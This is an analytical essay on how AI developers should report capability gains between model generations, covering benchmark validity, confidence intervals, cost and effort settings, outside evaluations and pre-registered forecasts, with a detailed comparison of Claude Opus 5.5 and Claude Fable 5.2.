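Some achievements show a new ability without needing a scale to measure it. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. It implies that an ordinary computer never needs exponentially more looks at the data than a quantum computer to answer a yes-or-no question correctly on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

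This result avoids several weaknesses of benchmarks. The model can't have memorised the proof, since nobody had one, and Lean rejects false steps however pleasant the style. The proof therefore shows that this model, in this system and with this amount of computation, could solve a problem that experts had failed to solve.

A single success does not establish how often the model would succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, and one success in 100 attempts is compatible with a rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%. A reader who sees only the successes can't tell these cases apart, so a list of solved problems is much more informative if it also includes the problems the model failed to solve.

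A first success also depends on how many times people try. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its runs has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 runs. A model that solves it in half its runs needs only five runs for a similar chance. The second model is 50 times as reliable, but a headline reporting only that the problem was solved would be the same for both.

A first success also doesn't show that the new model made the difference. The research system, the computing budget or the choice of problem could each explain it. To find out, someone would have to give an older model the same problem under the same conditions. The comparison soon becomes impossible with later models, because their training data may contain the published proof.

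A model that has won a game once may go on to win it rarely or almost every time, and only repeated attempts show which. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty, but only 17% at the hardest. The best human players win an estimated 85% at the hardest difficulty.

Low reliability matters less for a mathematical proof, because a computer can reject the failed attempts and one success is enough. Much other work cannot be checked this way. Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, and it wrote six playable games on its first try. He also asked it for a website about W. H. Auden's notoriously hard literature course. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was childish. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick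 pointed it out, but it had not identified any of them itself.

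## How should the difference between two generations be reported?

Paid projects, experiments with people and joint scales each measure a different part of the gap between two models, so a company that wants to report the whole gap has to combine several of them and explain how it got each figure. The most detailed published advice on how to do this is about benchmarks.

### What Bean and colleagues found

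Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see whether they measure what their makers say they measure. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts choose and assess the final set. Nearly every article had a weakness somewhere:

- About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
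- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- About 43% reused material from existing benchmarks.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measures the intended ability.

Reusing material can limit a test in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

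Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability, and measure its components separately.
2. Keep other demands, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range the test is meant to cover.
4. Explain the limits of any reused material.
5. Check for contamination and hold some questions back.
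6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether models fail for the intended reason.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

When they apply this list to GSM8K, they find that it is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but not clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning in general. A company that reports a gain on GSM8K should therefore call it a gain in school mathematics.

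Pairs of reviewers in the review agreed only moderately when they assessed the same articles (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. These now make up much of the results table typically published with a new model.

### What regulators and evaluators ask for

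Public rules mostly concern dangerous abilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closer to a comparison of generations. Developers who sign it agree to describe a model's capabilities to the EU's AI Office, including how they differ from those of their other models. Neither specifies how to measure the difference.

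METR's evaluation reports set a better example. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives the baseline, the size of the result and its uncertainty in a few lines. METR calls the model a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5 and estimates its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which it describes as on trend. A note at the top discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

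### The parts of an informative statement

A statement about a new model needs a named baseline, because the same score can be a large gain over one model and a small gain over another. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. That is 16.7 points above Claude Fable 5.1, the model it replaced, but only 3.6 points above Claude Opus 5.5, the cheaper model that many customers already used. The statement also needs to give the size of the gain. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos Preview showed a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, but readers can't tell from that description how much the scores rose.

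The conditions and the cost matter just as much. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives several costs per FrontierCode task, taken from Anthropic's system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release. The table combines these costs with the scores Anthropic published for each effort setting.

| Model and effort setting | FrontierCode score | Cost per task |
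|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Max | 45.5% | $12.82 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, High | 45.3% | $6.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Max | 45.7% | $44.70 |

From these four results, a writer could truthfully report that Fable 5.2 matches Opus 5.5 at about half the cost, beats it by 3.6 points for 11% more money, or gains almost nothing at three and a half times the cost. Time matters too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average of 44 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that this suits overnight work but not a tool that someone is waiting for.

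The reported difference needs a confidence interval so that readers don't mistake noise for progress. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode with 132 tasks. If Anthropic used the same number, the 3.6-point gap has a rough 95% interval from −8 to +16 points. A developer could publish a narrower interval by comparing the two models' answers task by task.

A list of which kinds of task improved and which didn't lets readers look up the kind of work they do. To claim better mathematical reasoning, a company should show gains on several mathematics tests, since Kearns expects different measures of the same ability to agree to some degree. If only one test shows a gain, the company should report a gain on that test, not in mathematical reasoning. The list should also include the kinds of task that the new model does worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations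 the model handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. These are safety results, but a company could report lost skills in the same way.

An example of a task that only the newer model can do helps readers understand what the numbers mean, provided that the older model tried the same task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives a good example, in which Anthropic asked the models to shorten loading times on every page of a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the app behaved. The same post describes a tester who moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, but without an attempt by Opus 5, this doesn't show a difference between the models.

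Finally, the statement should list what nobody measured. Otherwise readers can't tell an ability that stayed the same from one that the company didn't test.

### From Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. They belong to different product lines, and Fable's tokens cost twice as much, so this comparison answers a customer's question about whether to switch. It doesn't measure seven weeks of progress. A short version for the public could read:

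> Claude Fable 5.2 is better than Claude Opus 5.5 at long technical jobs, but most people will notice little difference in everyday use. Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as the professional's on 41% of 240 real freelance projects, compared with 21% for Opus 5.5. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 12 and 28 points. Fable 5.2 also did much better in simulated robotics. The two models were about level on office projects judged side by side, and Fable 5.2 matched Opus 5.5 on software changes at about half the cost. In one 30-hour run, about 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic, which makes both models, ran these tests. The tests did not measure how much faster people work with one model than with the other.

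The sentence about everyday use is based on advice from Mowshowitz and Anthropic, not on a score. The Fermat example is also weaker than the web-app example. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same job, but Vonk (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that the comparison uses only one run per model.

Specialists need the full set of results. The scores below come from Anthropic, except in the last six rows. Anthropic tested each model at its highest effort setting unless the last column gives another. Anthropic's table has no intervals, so those shown here are rough calculations that count each task once and ignore pairing. "Missing" means that neither Anthropic's table nor Artificial Analysis' page for the model gives the figure.

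| Measure | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Gap (rough 95% interval) | Differences in conditions and missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 21.3% | 41.3% | +20.0 (12 to 28) | Fable at High effort |
| Robotics simulation (RoboDojo Sim) | 39.4% | 64.9% | +25.5 | Interval missing |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 58.7% | 74.6% | +15.9 (0.5 to 31) | Interval assumes 70 tasks |
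| Software changes (FrontierCode 2.0) | 45.5% | 49.1% | +3.6 (−8 to 16) | Fable at Xhigh effort; interval assumes 132 tasks |
| Long software projects (FrontierSWE v2) | 62.3% | 69.9% | +7.6 | Interval missing |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 42.5% | 51.4% | +8.9 | Interval missing |
| Web research (WANDR) | 72.3% | 82.1% | +9.8 | Interval missing |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 87.2% | 89.3% | +2.1 | Interval missing; offline tasks only |
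| Reading charts (Chartography) | 64.4% | 73.4% | +9.0 | Interval missing |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | 67.7% | 74.2% | +6.5 | Interval missing |
| Office projects, written criteria (AA-Briefcase) | 61.2% | 66.1% | +4.9 | Interval missing |
| Office projects, side by side (AA-Briefcase) | 1800 | 1785 | −15 | Interval missing |
| Cyberattack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 67.6% | 76.3% | +8.7 | Mythos 5.2 in place of Fable; Opus without safeguards; interval missing |
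| Finding known software flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | 81.3% | 89.6% | +8.3 | As in the row above |
| Protein design | 82.6% | 85.1% | +2.5 | As in the row above |
| Intelligence Index | 58 | 65 | +7 | Both at maximum effort; interval missing |
| Cost per Intelligence Index task | $10.04 | $26.54 | 2.6 times | Both at maximum effort |
| Building 3D scenes (AA-3D) | 1202 | 1271 | +69 (31 to 107) | Date of Fable's test missing |
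| Epoch Capabilities Index | Missing | Missing | Missing | Both values would have to come from the same fit |
| METR time horizon | Missing | Missing | Missing | METR may measure a release late or skip it |
| Uplift for people at work | Missing | Missing | Missing | Needs an experiment that gives similar people each model |

EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable's rating, which makes it possible to estimate an interval for its 69-point lead over Opus 5.5. That estimate assumes that Opus 5.5's rating is about as uncertain as that of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had a similar score. Under the usual Elo formula, a 69-point lead means judges would prefer Fable's scene about 60% of the time.

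The three cybersecurity and biology tests used Mythos 5.2, but when a customer's question triggers Fable 5.2's safeguards, an older Opus model usually answers it. Those rows therefore don't show what an ordinary user would gain.

Comparing results from different versions of the Intelligence Index can be misleading even when the scores match. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, a page from September, also puts Opus 5.5 at 58 points, but it uses the earlier version of the index, which had ten tests and on which a task cost $5.98. Someone who compared that page with Fable's newer one would happen to get the right gap in points but would think Fable cost 4.4 times as much per task instead of 2.6 times.

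Readers can confuse two versions of an index within a company's own document. The day after Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview, it renamed its private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index because readers could mistake it for the public one.

### Obstacles to better reports

Even a careful report will probably reach most people as one sentence. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, wrote that the model "performs much better than any Anthropic model released before it". That fairly summarizes the gains over Fable 5.1, but not the results for office projects, where judges rated Opus 5.5 slightly higher. A company can't prevent such summaries, but it can write the sentence it would like people to repeat. "Twice as many freelance projects done to a professional standard" is still short, and it specifies the work. However, it is also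 the most flattering comparison available, and a sentence based on FrontierCode would make the models look nearly equal. The company therefore needs to explain its choice of headline test before it sees the scores.

A fixed list of tests would limit that choice, but it would also tell developers what to train for. Bean and colleagues warn that this can happen without cheating. When many people try to improve on a popular benchmark, the methods that suit it survive. A safer standard would specify what the statement must include and let the tests change, with some tasks held back each time. Readers could then no longer compare results directly with last year's table, unless enough models had been run on both the old and new tests to put the tests on a joint scale.

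Results from tests of dangerous abilities are hard to report openly. Publishing a set of bioweapons questions could help an attacker, but readers can't judge a result without knowing what the model had to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a result from Anthropic's system card. Experts worked on biology tasks with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement and asks what higher number would have made Anthropic treat the model as more dangerous. A company could answer that without publishing any test questions by stating the threshold in advance, reporting how far each generation falls short of it, and showing the tasks only to regulators or outside evaluators.

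The hardest problem is that the developer reports on its own product. Vonk points out that the results of all 14 tests in the Fable 5.2 table are Anthropic's own measurements. Outsiders can't tell which tests or settings the company left out.

### Outside tests and registered predictions

Outside testers can check a developer's measurements, but those who test a model before its release depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could edit METR's summary, as it could for Mythos 5.2. METR examined only the model's effect on AI research and development, so its evaluation couldn't confirm most of the improvements described in Anthropic's launch post.

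Testers who wait until results are public need no one's permission. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses in software and at building attacks that exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale and found a major advance in building attacks. Most of those benchmarks test that skill, so the claim about finding weaknesses remained less certain. The analysis also came two months after Anthropic announced the model.

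If a company chooses which tests to report after seeing the results, an independent rerun will confirm every number and still give a flattering picture. Registering a prediction beforehand addresses this problem by fixing the test, the expected score and the range that would count as a surprise. OpenAI made such forecasts of GPT-4's programming results, and Wildeford, an outsider, made one of GPT-5's time horizon. Both were largely accurate.

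A useful prediction of a new model's score has to specify the version of the model and a test that can measure scores as high as the one predicted. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* forecast a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It started from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and converted the new model's higher capability score into 2.86 doublings. METR then estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The forecast is well above that interval, but METR had tested an early version of the model and had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure, so the forecast may have been wrong by less than it seems.

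Comparing a model with a past trend is a weaker but more common substitute. Anthropic fitted a line through eight of its earlier leading models, which had gained about 13.6 points a year on its internal index, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1 point above the line, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend and was within the margin of error. This gives readers the size of the change, a baseline and some indication of the uncertainty. However, Anthropic published the comparison along with the model, so it could have chosen where to start the line after seeing the score.

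Developers have a reason to register low forecasts, because a model that beats expectations makes better news than one that meets them. Outsiders lack this incentive, but they don't know how much computation the developer used or what it changed in training. If both published a forecast range for the same test before release, a result above the developer's range but inside the outsiders' would suggest that the developer's forecast was deliberately low.
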